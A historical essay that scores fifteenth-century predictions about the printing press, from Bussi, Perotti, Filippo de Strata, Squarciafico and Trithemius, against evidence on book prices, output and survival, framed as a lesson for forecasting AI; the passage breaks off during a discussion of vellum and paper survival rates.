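# What Observers of Early Printing Predicted, What Happened, and What It Suggests for Forecasting AI

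## Printing, its first observers and how to score an old prediction

Printing with movable metal type began in Europe around 1450 in Mainz, where Johann Gutenberg developed the method with money from a local businessman, Johann Fust. By 1500, printers had set up shop in more than two hundred European towns. Educated people wrote about printing almost at once. They mostly praised it or complained about it, but some also predicted that it would spread learning, corrupt readers or bring down the pope. In recent decades, writers trying to predict the effects of the internet, and later of artificial intelligence, have used this history as a precedent. Enough time has passed to check the old forecasts, unlike those about AI.

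To check an old prediction about printing, you need to know what printing changed. Our knowledge of its effects in the fifteenth century is patchier than you would think from the round numbers in popular histories.

### From the pen to the press

In 1400 a European who wanted a book usually needed somebody to copy it by hand. Monks had done this work for centuries, but the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe* describes how lay stationers in university towns began to replace them in the twelfth century. A stationer split a text into portions, gave each to a different copyist and paid by the piece, an arrangement called the pecia system. The commercial book trade was about three hundred years old when Gutenberg started. Monasteries were still copying books too, and Eisenstein places the "last golden age" of their writing rooms in the decades around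 his invention.

Gutenberg devised a way to make letters in bulk. In the form that became standard, a craftsman cut a letter in relief on the end of a steel punch and hammered it into softer metal, leaving a hollow. He fitted the hollow into a mould and poured in a molten alloy, mostly lead, to cast a piece of type. He could repeat this to make as many identical letters as he liked. A compositor then lined up the type to make pages. Another workman dabbed it with oil-based ink, because a scribe's watery ink would not cling to metal, and a press squeezed a sheet against it. Once the shop had printed enough sheets, workmen sorted the type back into its cases and reused it for the next pages.

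Rivals found type casting hard to imitate. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar notes that the knowledge stayed partly secret for nearly a century and that the earliest known published account of the technique dates from 1540.

Scribes had long used both paper and vellum (prepared animal skin), and Gutenberg printed on both. Needham's *Book Production on Paper and Vellum in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries* puts the print run of the Gutenberg Bible at 158 or 180 copies, a quarter or more of them on vellum. But from the early 1470s printers worked mainly on paper. A Florentine stationer's inventory of 1476 suggests that a sheet of vellum cost eleven to thirteen times as much as a sheet of paper of the same size.

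A scribe's second copy took as long as the first, but a printer paid to set the type only once, and each extra copy then cost him little more than paper, ink and a few pulls of the press. He therefore had every reason to print hundreds of copies, and then he had to find hundreds of buyers. An edition, meaning all the copies from one setting of type, usually ran to several hundred in this period. One business contract shows that the Mainz printer Peter Schöffer produced exactly 400 copies of an edition of papal law that he finished in 1473.

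### How many books, and how cheap

The best counts come from catalogues of incunabula, the books printed in Europe before 1501. Cristina Dondi (2020), in *The 15cBOOKTRADE Project and the Study of Incunabula as Historical Sources*, finds 261 places in Europe where somebody tried printing. Dittmar's count is lower, at 205 of 1,811 cities, largely because he leaves out monasteries and other places too small for his population data. Printing spread very unevenly. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press in 1500, while about 250 shops in Venice had printed at least 3,788 editions, roughly one in eight of all surviving editions.

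The British Library's *Incunabula Short Title Catalogue* listed 30,596 editions in October 2024, but that total includes some sixteenth-century books that earlier cataloguers misdated. Dondi's 2019 search of the same catalogue for items dated before 1501 found 28,478. It is harder to say how many editions have vanished without trace. *The survival chance of books*, on the Dutch book-history site Bibliopolis, puts the share at 5 percent at most. That looks low for cheap schoolbooks, which pupils wore to pieces. Needham reports that all the many early Mainz printings of Donatus, the standard Latin grammar, survive only in fragments.

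The number of copies is an estimate based on that count. Dondi multiplies 28,500 editions by 500 copies each, a figure she considers very conservative, and gets a little over 14 million. Bibliopolis gives 17 million, of which about 520,000 still exist. The total depends heavily on the assumed print run. Eisenstein puts the average early edition at anywhere from 200 to 1,000 copies, which would put the total between 5.7 million and 28.5 million. Historians know the actual print run of only a few hundred editions. Eric White, writing for the Consortium of European Research Libraries (CERL), notes that lost editions further weaken such estimates. The total probably can't be narrowed beyond a range of 10 to 20 million.

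It is hard to compare the output of the early presses with that of scribes, because Eisenstein says there are no figures at all for the last fifty years of hand copying. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) estimated European book production from the sixth century to the eighteenth and found average growth of around one percent a year, so output was rising long before Gutenberg. In a passage quoted by Our World in Data, they also estimated that Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. They think their figures are too low. Dondi considers the figures bad and says that economists who use such data, including Dittmar, are relying on unsound evidence. Her criticism is stronger against totals of copies and manuscripts than against Dittmar's list of towns with presses, because he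 took most of that list from the same catalogue she uses.

Printed books eventually became much cheaper. In the 1460s they still cost as much as manuscripts, according to Dondi (2020), in *From the Corpus Iuris to 'psalterioli da puti', on Parchment, Bound, Gilt*. She collected prices that early owners wrote inside their books and compared them with the ledger of Francesco de Madiis, a Venetian bookseller who sold about 25,000 printed copies between 1484 and 1488. Her most striking comparison is for a handbook on church ritual. Venetian monks paid 18 ducats for a Mainz copy in 1461, and de Madiis later sold a Venetian edition for 50 soldi. Dondi converts the 18 ducats to 1,240 soldi, but at her own rate of 124 soldi to the ducat they come to 2,232, so the drop is even steeper than she says. The comparison is poor, though, because the monks' copy was on parchment and the one de Madiis sold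 was on paper.

Cicero's letters allow a better comparison. A canon lawyer in Rome bought a copy in 1468 for 4 florins, a sum Dondi puts at several hundred soldi. That copy was almost certainly on paper, because Needham knows of nothing its printers produced on vellum before 1468. De Madiis later sold the same work for 40 soldi, so the price of this one title fell to roughly a tenth in under twenty years.

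Average prices fell less dramatically. Dittmar cites Dutch data showing that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and English data showing a 75 percent fall by 1530. His later study with Skipper Seabold, summarised in Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019), found that prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century. That rate compounds to a fall of about 70 percent over fifty years, close to the Dutch figure. After adjusting for the books' content and format, Dittmar and Seabold put the fall at 1.7 percent a year, or about 58 percent over fifty years.

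Those two rates differ because printers changed the kinds of books they sold as well as lowering prices. This is the central argument of the economic historian Qiyi Charlotte Zhao, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025). She argues that the economics of the press led printers to produce shorter, simpler books for poorer and less literate readers. It also led them to print a wider variety, since a printer did better by trading different titles with other towns than by competing over the same ones. A forecaster in 1460 who expected the same books at lower prices would have missed much of what happened.

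### Whose opinions survive

Nearly everyone whose opinion of early printing survives could write well, often in Latin, and had some stake in books. Churchmen and scholars wanted texts, and printers praised their own trade, often in the books they were selling. Rulers' views survive mainly in the grants and bans they issued.

Most working scribes and illuminators left no record of what they thought about printing. We shouldn't assume they resented it, because Eisenstein argues in *Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, her later book on attitudes to the press, that printing at first kept them busier than ever. Rich buyers still wanted luxury manuscripts, and early printed books needed people to add initials and decoration by hand.

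The new customers also left no record of what they thought the press would do to their city or their church, and neither did the majority who could not read. De Madiis's ledger is good evidence of what the customers paid. About 1,160 of its 6,950 sales were for 10 soldi or less, and Dondi finds that ordinary Venetians steadily bought primers.

### A rule for scoring

A forecast is a statement about a future effect that could turn out true or false. Much of what the literate minority wrote about printing does not fit this definition. A scholar who complains that a printed edition of Cicero is full of mistakes is describing the present, and a poet who thanks God for the press fifty years after its invention is praising something that has already happened.

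To score an old forecast, a reader first identifies the effect the writer predicted, along with its direction, size, date and cause. The reader then compares the forecast with what historians have found and gives one of four verdicts: right, right in direction but wrong in size or date, wrong, or too vague to judge. A forecast that gave no size or date can still be right, but the reader should note that it was easier to get right. The cause doesn't affect the verdict, but it is worth recording because a writer who predicted the right effect from the wrong cause has given no reason to trust their next prediction.

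Suppose a fictional abbot wrote this in 1480: "Within twenty years the presses will halve the price of a psalter, because one workman now does the work of many scribes. No one will then pay a scribe. Great changes will follow." His three claims should be scored separately.

- The first names an effect, a direction, a size, a date and a cause. At Dittmar and Seabold's average of 2.4 percent a year, prices would have fallen by a little under 40 percent by 1500, so the abbot is right in direction but wrong in size. He has the cause right.
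- The second is wrong, at least by 1500, since people were still paying scribes.
- The third is too vague to judge. It is also the sentence that a modern historian would be most likely to quote.

That last point involves hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once you know it. A reader who knows about Luther and Newton will read both into "great changes". The abbot's contemporaries could not have done so, and if printing had died out in 1490, some other upheaval would have fit the phrase just as well. One guard against this is to count a statement as a forecast only if two people in 1480 could have agreed on how to settle a bet on it.

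The second trap is selection. A remark became famous only if someone wrote it down, copies survived, and a historian found it striking. Remarks that seem to foresee the modern world are striking, and so are spectacularly wrong ones, but a dull guess that prices might fall a little is not. If six of ten famous remarks proved right, we would still know very little about how well people in the fifteenth century could predict, because nobody knows how many other remarks were forgotten. We certainly couldn't measure calibration, the match between how confident forecasters are and how often they are right.

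The filters also favour printing's supporters. In a passage from *Divine Art, Infernal Machine* reproduced in Whiki's reading notes, *Eisenstein 2011*, Eisenstein observes that opponents of printing were at a disadvantage because the people they opposed controlled the most powerful means of publicity. She still thinks the early enthusiasm was real and outweighed the hostility. She may well be right, but we can't tell from the surviving opinions by how much.

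### Fust, Faustus and the hostile monks

Later writers made up some of the famous reactions to early printing. The best known concerns Johann Fust, Gutenberg's backer. In a version from a nineteenth-century biographical dictionary, which Eisenstein reprints, Fust takes printed Bibles to Paris and sells them as manuscripts for 60 crowns, while scribes are asking 500. He produces more as fast as people want them and cuts the price to 30. The copies are strangely alike, and Parisians denounce him as a magician, say that the red ink is his blood, and drive him out. Daniel Defoe had told a similar tale in the early eighteenth century, in which learned doctors notice that even the blots match. Both writers took the story to be the origin of the legend of Doctor Faustus, who sold his soul to the devil.

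The dates do not fit, because Fust died in 1466 and Eisenstein places the birth of Johann Georg Faustus, the magician behind the legend, around 1480. An eighteenth-century anticlerical dictionary added that monks who hated printers had spread the lie. Eisenstein judges these tales of hostile monks, accusations of witchcraft and ruined scribes to be apparently baseless. She finds little or no evidence that anyone in the fifteenth century rejected printing outright. Yet her own publisher, in its description of her book, still says that some people saw the early press as black magic.

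She acknowledges that negative remarks are easy to find, but says their authors were usually attacking careless or greedy printers rather than printing itself. Dittmar likewise reports, in a column for the economics site VoxEU, that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist the spread of presses.

The Fust story reflects hindsight. The Parisians in it are astonished by speed, low prices and identical copies, the features that a writer in 1720 or 1850 knew had mattered. Counting the story as a popular reaction from the 1460s would credit people of that decade with knowledge that came much later.

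### Distance from Mainz

Even a genuine, clearly worded forecast can only be scored by comparing it with what happened. The counts and prices above are rough, but they are good enough for judging forecasts of direct effects, which follow from cheaper copying itself. Indirect effects depend on what people and institutions did with cheap copies, and the evidence for them is harder to interpret.

The claim that printing would make towns prosper is hard to test. Towns that had a press by 1500 grew faster over the next century, by about 20 percentage points on Dittmar's simplest comparison. But printers were businessmen and may have chosen towns that were about to do well anyway, so the presses may not have caused the growth.

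Dittmar gets round this problem by using each town's distance from Mainz. Because the casting of type was a trade secret, the men who carried it to other cities between 1450 and 1500 were overwhelmingly Germans, most of whom had learned it from Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices. They spread outwards from Mainz, so a nearby town was likelier to get an early press than a similar town far away, for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Dittmar first estimates how likely each town was to have a press given its distance from Mainz, then tests whether the towns with a higher estimated likelihood grew faster after 1500. In effect, he treats distance as a source of chance variation in which towns got presses. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

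The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected a town's later growth only by changing its chance of an early press. If towns near the middle Rhine boomed after 1500 for some other reason, such as a shift in trade routes, Dittmar would be wrongly attributing that growth to printing. No test can rule that out completely, but he offers two checks. Distance from Mainz does not predict how towns grew before printing arrived, and when he measures distance from Venice, Amsterdam, London or Wittenberg instead, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

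The estimate based on distance from Mainz puts the growth advantage for 1500 to 1600 at about 60 percentage points, three times the figure from the simple comparison. Printers may have tended to settle in places with weaker prospects, which would hide part of the benefit in the simple comparison. Dittmar finds that they favoured big towns, which usually grew slowly. But the higher estimate could also mean that being near Mainz helped towns grow in some other way, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the 60-point figure.

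## First reactions in the age of the earliest printed books, 1455 to 1490

The earliest surviving account of printed books in Europe is a letter of 12 March 1455. Aeneas Silvius Piccolomini, an Italian bishop who later became Pope Pius II, wrote it from Austria to Juan de Carvajal, a Spanish cardinal in Rome. In Frankfurt the year before, Piccolomini had come across a "miraculous man" and seen unbound sections of a Bible, in lettering so clean that the cardinal could have read it without glasses. Gandy (2025), in *Introducing the Early European Print collection*, quotes the letter in translation and thinks the man was more likely Johann Fust than Gutenberg.

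Witnesses had told Piccolomini that 158 copies existed, or perhaps 180, and Needham gives the same figures for the print run. Piccolomini promised to try to buy one for the cardinal but expected to fail, because he had heard that buyers had claimed every copy before the printers finished. He admired the workmanship but made no other forecast in the letter, and wrote nothing about how such books might affect the Church he would soon lead.

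Other early admirers also focused on what printing could already do. Eisenstein notes that the architect and scholar Leon Battista Alberti praised its efficiency in 1466. The Venetian physician Nicolaus Gupalatinus called printing a miracle, though he was not a neutral observer, since he had persuaded a printer to publish a medical treatise. Benedetto Brugnoli, a humanist (a scholar of classical Latin and Greek), estimated that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred had copied in a year. The historian Alexander Lee quotes this estimate in Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. Taken literally, it means that each printer could produce books at least sixty times as fast as a copyist.

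Giovanni Andrea Bussi went further and said who would benefit. He was bishop of Aleria in Corsica and chief editor for Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, two Germans who had opened Italy's first press near Rome in 1465. In a 1468 letter to Pope Paul II, which his employers printed in their edition of Saint Jerome, he wrote that God had given Christendom a gift "which enables even the pauper to acquire books" and that prices had fallen by 80 percent. History of Information takes the passage from Rudolf Hirsch's history of the early book trade.

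Bussi was promoting his employers' goods, but his figure is reasonable as a comparison of costs. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, estimates that hand copying cost four or five times as much as printing, which implies a saving of 75 to 80 percent. Dondi's prices show that buyers in 1468 were not yet getting that saving. By Kostylo's wage figures, a typesetter would have worked most of a month to earn the 4 florins that the canon lawyer in Rome paid for his Cicero that year. The poor buyers Bussi had in mind had to wait for the cheap little books that de Madiis was selling in Venice in the 1480s.

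### Did anyone notice a break?

Historians disagree about how strong an impression the first printed books made. Needham holds that they struck literate people at once, and that readers accepted them as a success from the start. But Silvia Rizzo studied the words humanists used for books and, according to a reviewer whom Eisenstein quotes, showed that humanists drew no distinct line between a manuscript and a printed book. Martin Lowry, a historian of Venetian printing, describes the city's men of letters as "thrown into complete disarray", but he also finds a full range of opinion, from acclaim to rejection.

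Eisenstein points out that this dispute confuses whether people noticed printing with whether they liked it. She agrees with Needham that they noticed it, but complains that he quotes only the praise. She notes that one fifteenth-century scholar sometimes wondered whether printing was a blessing or a curse.

The best evidence for a gradual change comes from how people handled books. Readers bought manuscripts and printed books in the same shops, put them on the same shelves and sometimes gave them the same bindings. When they discussed a text, they did not always mention whether their copy was printed or handwritten. But this is weak evidence about what they thought of the press. In the 1470s the scholar Domizio Calderini attacked a rival's edition of Pliny and called the printed copies *codices*, an old word for manuscript books. Yet he understood that printing had reproduced his rival's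 mistakes in hundreds of copies, because he boasted that four hundred of these *codices* were witnesses to them.

### Perotti and the faulty Pliny

The rival was Niccolò Perotti, archbishop of Siponto, who had earlier made much the same attack on Bussi. In 1470 Sweynheym and Pannartz printed Bussi's edition of the *Natural History*, Pliny the Elder's huge Roman encyclopedia. Perotti found it full of errors and complained in a letter to an acquaintance, Francesco Guarneri.

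The historian Martin Davies summarises the argument in a passage that appears in History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*. Perotti had thought printing an inestimable benefit to mankind until he saw Bussi's edition of Pliny. He then realised that men of little learning could publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies, with nobody responsible for checking it. A careless scribe spoiled one copy at a time, but a hurried editor might spoil a whole edition by taking the first manuscript that came to hand and "correcting" it by guesswork. Perotti proposed that the pope appoint a competent scholar, and he had himself in mind, to supervise all printing in Rome.

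Monfasani (1988), in *The First Call for Press Censorship*, stresses that this proposal had nothing to do with religion, morals or politics, the concerns behind the official censorship that began in Cologne at the end of the 1470s. An earlier scholar, Giovanni Mercati, had dated the letter to shortly before Perotti published his own Pliny in 1473 and took it as a kind of advertisement. Monfasani moves it back to about 1470, partly because Perotti flatters Cardinal Marco Barbo as a great patron at the ruler's side, a role Barbo could play only until his uncle, Paul II, died in 1471. This earlier date seems sounder, and it means Perotti had no competing edition to sell yet, though he was certainly seeking a job.

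His criticism of the book had some basis. Early in 1471 another humanist, Giorgio Merula, independently drew up a sample of errors in it. Merula sent the sample from Venice to a friend and asked him to show it to Bussi.

Soon afterwards, Bussi left to become papal librarian, and Perotti prepared a new Pliny for the same printers. Calderini then accused Perotti of corrupting the text in 275 places, although the title of the attack has 270. Calderini claimed to own the copy in which Perotti had marked his changes for the printers. He was Perotti's enemy, so his count deserves some suspicion, but other scholars also criticised the edition. Davies says they received it no more kindly than Perotti had received Bussi's.

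Perotti was right about how errors would spread. Lee describes a wildly inaccurate edition of Ovid that came out in Bologna in about 1471. Readers prized it because it was the first, and a far better edition that came out in Rome a few months later was forgotten. Perotti missed that printing could also help scholars correct a text. Angelo Poliziano, a leading scholar of the next generation, used Perotti's own faulty edition as his base when he compared readings of Pliny. Nobody took up Perotti's plan for a papal corrector, so we can't say whether it would have worked, though his own record as an editor gives some reason for doubt.

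### Filippo de Strata's address to the Doge

Perotti wanted supervision, but Filippo de Strata, who copied and translated books in Venice, wanted the presses gone. Some time between August 1473 and December 1474, he addressed a Latin poem against printing to Nicolò Marcello, the city's Doge, or head of state.

Accounts differ about which religious order Filippo de Strata belonged to. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing*, which reproduces Shelagh Grier's English translation, places him in the Benedictine community of San Cipriano on the island of Murano. Schmitz, in *Oltre Benjamin*, calls him a Dominican and cites several specialist studies that do the same. According to Lee, he joined the Dominicans young and then spent most of his adult life at San Cipriano. He was most likely a Dominican friar who lived in a Benedictine house.

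He also wanted patronage. With the poem he sent a book of saints' lives that he had translated and copied out himself, and he openly hoped for a gift or reward, so he had an interest in praising handwriting.

Filippo begins by telling the Doge that printers have driven respectable copyists from their homes, and he counts himself among the victims. He says the printers sell so cheaply that "a true writer dies of hunger" ("writer" means scribe in this translation). Filippo lived in a religious community, so he was unlikely to starve, but other copyists had no such protection.

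He objects most heatedly to the corruption of the young. He complains that printers are selling Tibullus and Ovid, Roman love poets, at prices anyone can afford, and that girls are reading Ovid "to learn sinfulness". History of Information suggests he was exaggerating, since Venetian printers had so far issued mostly tame classical authors, with Ovid a possible exception. Printers did make love poetry cheaper, but nobody at the time could have measured whether young Venetians behaved any worse as a result.

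He also thinks cheap books produce false experts. "And so it happens that asses go to school," he writes. He mocks both people who rejoice that "for a small sum men turn themselves into doctors in three years" and brutes who enjoy the fraudulent title of teacher.

Schmitz gives a longer and much more striking version of this complaint. Readers will compare theological texts for themselves, the experts will turn out to contradict one another, and scholarship and the Church will both lose authority. Every cook and stable boy will set up as a master. These words come from a 1997 article by the German scholar Thomas Haye, who was summarising Filippo's thought and who also wrote that printing leads mankind into "nihilism". It may be a fair summary, but it can't count as a prediction from 1474, even though it sounds like a forecast of the Reformation, forty years early. The address to the Doge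 doesn't mention heresy or laymen interpreting the Bible.

Filippo's oddest claim comes near the end, when he imagines his opponents singing that Venice is well stuffed with books and replies that the city has never had so few books, or so few people wanting them. Yet a few lines earlier he was complaining that printers flood the market, and by Lee's count Venetian presses had issued 176 editions in about five years. Perhaps he meant that printed books did not deserve to be called books. He may have been closer to the truth about buyers, because the city's printers had just been through a slump.

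The authorities ignored him. He was still attacking printing about twenty years later, in an Italian poem.

### Squarciafico's abundance of books

A much shorter complaint, better known today, is that "abundance of books makes men less studious." It was made by Girolamo Squarciafico, an editor who worked for Venetian printers, and modern critics of electronic media like to quote it. The usual English wording comes from Lowry's 1979 book on the printer Aldus Manutius, and the remark is usually dated to 1477. But Squarciafico was also writing enthusiastically that year about the books he was helping to publish, so if the date is right, he was complaining about a trade that he promoted and lived by.

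Squarciafico returned to the subject in 1481, in a letter he pretended was from Francesco Filelfo, a famous scholar who had just died. In the letter, the great authors of the past talk in the afterlife about printing. Some praise it, while others complain that it has fallen into the hands of uneducated men who corrupt almost everything. A third group fears that their works will perish unless somebody prints them. It is risky to treat any of these speeches as Squarciafico's own opinion.

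Readers can at least check the fear about unprinted works. Filippo's poem is a small counterexample, since it survives in a manuscript in Venice. But Grier's English version did not appear until 1986, in an edition of 350 copies, which gives some support to the ghosts' fear of obscurity.

### What became of the scribes

Other copyists besides Filippo complained. In May 1472 the scribes of Genoa petitioned against the low prices of printed books, and the authorities turned them down. Their petition is an exception to Dittmar's statement that scribes did not resist the presses. An eighteenth-century bibliographer reported a second petition, from 1474, asking the republic to expel printers, but Schmitz notes that he may have misread the date of the first. In 1480 Antonio Sinibaldi, a scribe skilled enough to copy a prayer book for Lorenzo de' Medici, declared that his work had shrunk and that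 he had little to live on, though he was asking for tax relief and had reason to exaggerate.

The complaints also fit the chronology of book production. History of Information reports that scribes' output kept growing in the earliest years of printing. Uwe Neddermeyer, whom Schmitz quotes, dates the decisive rise of printing to 1468 or 1469 and the start of a crisis in manuscript production to 1470 or 1471. He says copying shops had fallen to second place behind printers only two years after that. Tilo Brandis puts the changeover later, around the 1480s. On either dating, printing became the usual way to distribute texts within about twenty to thirty-five years of its invention, and Filippo was writing during that change.

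Eisenstein's view that printing kept scribes busier than ever is therefore hard to accept without qualification. It holds for the first two decades, but after that mainly for expensive work. Noble families still wanted handwritten prayer books, and Federico da Montefeltro, the book-collecting duke of Urbino, preferred manuscripts, though he owned some printed books. Some scribes even copied from print. Schmitz describes luxury manuscripts, including one for King Edward IV, based on a book of philosophers' sayings that William Caxton, England's first printer, published in 1477.

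Illuminators decorated printed books. In one copy of a Bible commentary by Nicholas of Lyra, which Sweynheym and Pannartz printed in 1472, a painter added a saint holding an ointment jar in the margin. Bridwell Library's *N. de Lyra, Postillae, 1472* takes this as a sign that the book was for an institution dedicated to Mary Magdalen. Other craftsmen moved between copying and printing. Zacharias Callierges, a Cretan scribe, became a printer and returned to copying when the press failed.

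Nobody has counted the scribes, so we have to infer their fate from the books they made. Those who copied plain texts for students probably lost most of their work in the 1470s and 1480s, while those who could make beautiful manuscripts for rich customers had work for several more decades.

### The printers' own forecasts

Every printer who set a book in type was staking money on a forecast that a few hundred people would buy it soon enough to cover his debts. These forecasts are easier to score than the predictions in prefaces, because a printer who was wrong could go bankrupt.

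Gutenberg seems to have judged demand correctly. If Piccolomini's informants were right, the Bible sold out before he finished it. But Fust sued him and won, and by late 1455, according to Bridwell Library's *Papal Indulgence 1480*, the Bible type had apparently passed to Fust and Peter Schöffer. Gutenberg probably lost the type because he had to pay for metal, paper, vellum and labour long before the buyers paid him.

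Fust and Schöffer's next Bible, dated 1462, sold more slowly. Schöffer was still advertising vellum copies in 1469 or 1470, according to Bridwell Library's *Peter Schoeffer*.

Sweynheym and Pannartz got into worse trouble. By 1472 they had printed more than ten thousand copies of 37 editions, mostly in runs of 275 or 300. That year, with their house full of unsold sheets, they petitioned the pope for support. They and their competitors had invested heavily in the Latin classics, but the humanists eager to buy them numbered only a few hundred. Monfasani counts about twenty-five classical editions from Rome between 1465 and 1469. Over the whole period to 1500, ancient authors made up only about 12 percent of the books printed there, and most of those books came from the early years.

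In 1469 the Venetian government gave Johannes of Speyer, a German, the exclusive right to print in the city and its territories for five years. Kostylo doubts that the councillors foresaw how printing would grow. Venice often granted monopolies to immigrants with useful skills, and this looked like another. Johannes died within months, the grant lapsed and other printers rushed in. She argues that Venice would never have become Europe's fastest-growing centre of publishing if the grant had run its full term.

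Printers soon produced too many books. They issued the same classics, often in corrupt pirated versions, and by 1473 people were complaining that books had flooded the city. Many new firms closed after one or two editions. A printer might have correctly judged how many people wanted a Cicero and still have failed, because he had not allowed for other printers issuing the same book.

Printers risked large sums. Kostylo puts the cost of paper and labour for a Venetian Bible of 1478 at 450 to 500 ducats for 930 copies, when a typesetter might earn 50 or 60 ducats a year. That is about half a ducat a copy, which was cheap for a Bible, but the printer had to raise the equivalent of roughly eight or nine years of a typesetter's wages before he sold any. In 1484 Ercole Busca, a printer in Padua, killed himself because of his debts.

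Printers kept failing even as output grew. They were right that Europe would buy enormous numbers of books, but many of them went broke before it did. Venice's total rose from 176 editions to 593 by 1480, on Lee's figures, yet of about a hundred printing houses that operated there up to 1490, only 23 were active in the next decade. Princeton University Library's *Epilogue* notes that some of the shops that opened in new towns after 1470 produced only one edition. In Italy, printing failed to establish itself permanently in most of the cities that tried it during its first fifty years, according to SFU Library's *Too Big to Fail?*.

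### Verdicts

Strictly speaking, only the printers made forecasts. The verdicts below treat the other claims as predictions that what the writer described would continue or spread.

| Who | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bussi, 1468 | Even the poor can buy books | Right in direction but wrong in date. Cheap small books were selling in Venice by the 1480s, though the very poor could not read them. |
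| Perotti, about 1470 | Unsupervised printers will spread faulty texts in hundreds of copies | Right |
| Filippo, 1473–74 | Printing ruins scribes | Right in direction but wrong in size. Routine copying shrank quickly, but luxury work survived. |
| Filippo, 1473–74 | Cheap love poetry corrupts the young | Too vague to judge |
| Filippo, 1473–74 | Cheap books create unqualified teachers | Too vague to judge. He gives no test of who was qualified. |
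| Filippo, 1473–74 | Venice has fewer books and fewer people who want them | Wrong, apart from the temporary slump in sales |
| Squarciafico, usually dated 1477 | Abundance of books makes men less studious | Too vague to judge |
| Many early printers | Enough people will buy this edition in time to pay for it | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |

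## Trithemius's case for copying by hand, 1492 to 1494

Johannes Trithemius used the presses constantly, unlike Filippo de Strata, though modern writers often quote him as another enemy of printing. He was abbot of Sponheim, a poor Benedictine monastery in western Germany, where he found 48 books in the library and left about two thousand, many of them printed. In the autumn of 1492, when he was thirty and had been abbot for nine years, he wrote *De laude scriptorum* ("In Praise of Scribes"), in which he urged monks to keep copying by hand.

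Trithemius's *De laude scriptorum* survives in full, so readers can check what he forecast. In *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*, Benecchi (2024) prints the Latin beside a French translation and explains how Trithemius came to write the work. In late August 1492 he went to Erfurt for the yearly meeting of the Bursfeld congregation, a group of reforming Benedictine houses. On the way back, Gerlach von Breitbach, the abbot of Deutz, asked him for something that would make his monks keener to copy. Trithemius sent him the text with a letter dated 8 October. Peter von Friedberg printed it in 1494 in Mainz, Gutenberg's town.

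Only the seventh of the sixteen chapters is mainly about printing. It opens with a monk asking why he should wear himself out copying when the press can fill a library for a modest sum. Trithemius thinks this monk is making excuses for laziness. He answers that parchment outlasts paper, that printers will never print everything, and that they make books carelessly. He also believes that copying does the copyist good, which is the subject of the sixth chapter.

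### A thousand years against two hundred

Trithemius says that writing on parchment (another name for vellum) can last a thousand years, while two hundred years would be a long time for print, which is on paper. History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* gives the popular English version, which calls two hundred years "the most you can expect" and is a little firmer than the Latin.

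The popular English translation seems to get the next sentence wrong, and so leaves out the boldest forecast in the passage. In that version, Trithemius remarks that many people think they can entrust their works to paper, and Benecchi's French is similar. But the Latin verb is *consumere*, to consume or destroy, and the more natural meaning is that many people expect print to perish through its own material. He had used the same verb in his first chapter, where he says in his own voice that print is wholly consumed in a short time. (In the manuscripts of 1492 he had written instead that it soon goes to pieces when wet.) In the seventh chapter he invites later readers to check the forecast, adding, "Posterity will judge this."

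Trithemius was right that parchment lasts. A Stuttgart library still holds a manuscript made nearly twelve hundred years ago, in about 820 to 830. *Preaching with the Hands* (Heinzer, 2021) reproduces its portrait of Saint Paul as a scribe.

Trithemius was right that parchment is tougher than paper, but his figure for how long paper lasts was much too low, and his forecast that print would perish with its paper was wrong. Papermakers in his day used linen and hemp rags, and their sheets can stay strong for centuries if kept dry. By the Bibliopolis estimate, about 520,000 incunabula survive. All are more than five hundred years old, and most are on paper.

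Trithemius gives no source for his figure of two hundred years for paper. Needham notes that Europeans had been writing books on paper for well over a century before Gutenberg, so the oldest paper books an abbot could have handled in 1492 were probably 150 to 200 years old. Parchment books had already lasted seven hundred years or more. Trithemius may have taken the age of the oldest paper he knew as a guide to how long paper could last. This is a guess, but it would explain the number, and it is an easy mistake to make with any new material.

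Trithemius's warning fits some later paper much better. In the nineteenth century, manufacturers switched from rags to wood pulp and treated it with acidic chemicals, and much of the paper they made turned brown and brittle within decades. A newspaper from the 1890s is often in worse condition than a book from the 1490s. Crediting Trithemius with foreseeing this would be hindsight, because he was writing about the rag paper of his own time.

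Trithemius was also making two comparisons at once, handwriting with print and parchment with paper. Benecchi points out that copyists by then also worked mostly on paper, and that Trithemius must have known it. Printers did not have to use paper, either. Needham reports that Fust and Schöffer printed their psalters of 1457 and 1459 entirely or almost entirely on vellum, and that they printed more vellum copies than paper ones of their 1462 Bible. By 1492 printed books were generally on paper because buyers had shown they were happy with the cheaper copies.

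### Many weak copies, one strong one

Even if paper had been as weak as Trithemius thought, he would have been wrong to expect that weakness alone to determine which books survived, because survival also depends on the number of copies.

Schöffer's 1472 edition of Gratian's *Decretum*, the standard collection of church law, gives a rough test of whether vellum outlasts paper. Needham counts about 95 surviving copies, twenty of them on vellum. He thinks the print run may have resembled that of Schöffer's 1473 book of papal law, which had 360 paper copies and 40 on vellum. If so, half the vellum copies have survived but only about a fifth of the paper ones. That supports Trithemius, although owners probably also took better care of the expensive copies. Even so, about 75 paper copies survive, compared with twenty on vellum.

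A Bible printed in Bamberg by 1461 is even stronger evidence against his argument. Fourteen more or less complete copies exist, all on paper. Scholars know there were vellum copies only because scraps of them turned up in the bindings of other books. Bookbinders liked vellum because it was tough, and they sometimes cut up books to get it. Eric White has sorted the scraps into what look like four original copies, one of which somebody at the Jesuit college in Munich broke up in the early seventeenth century.

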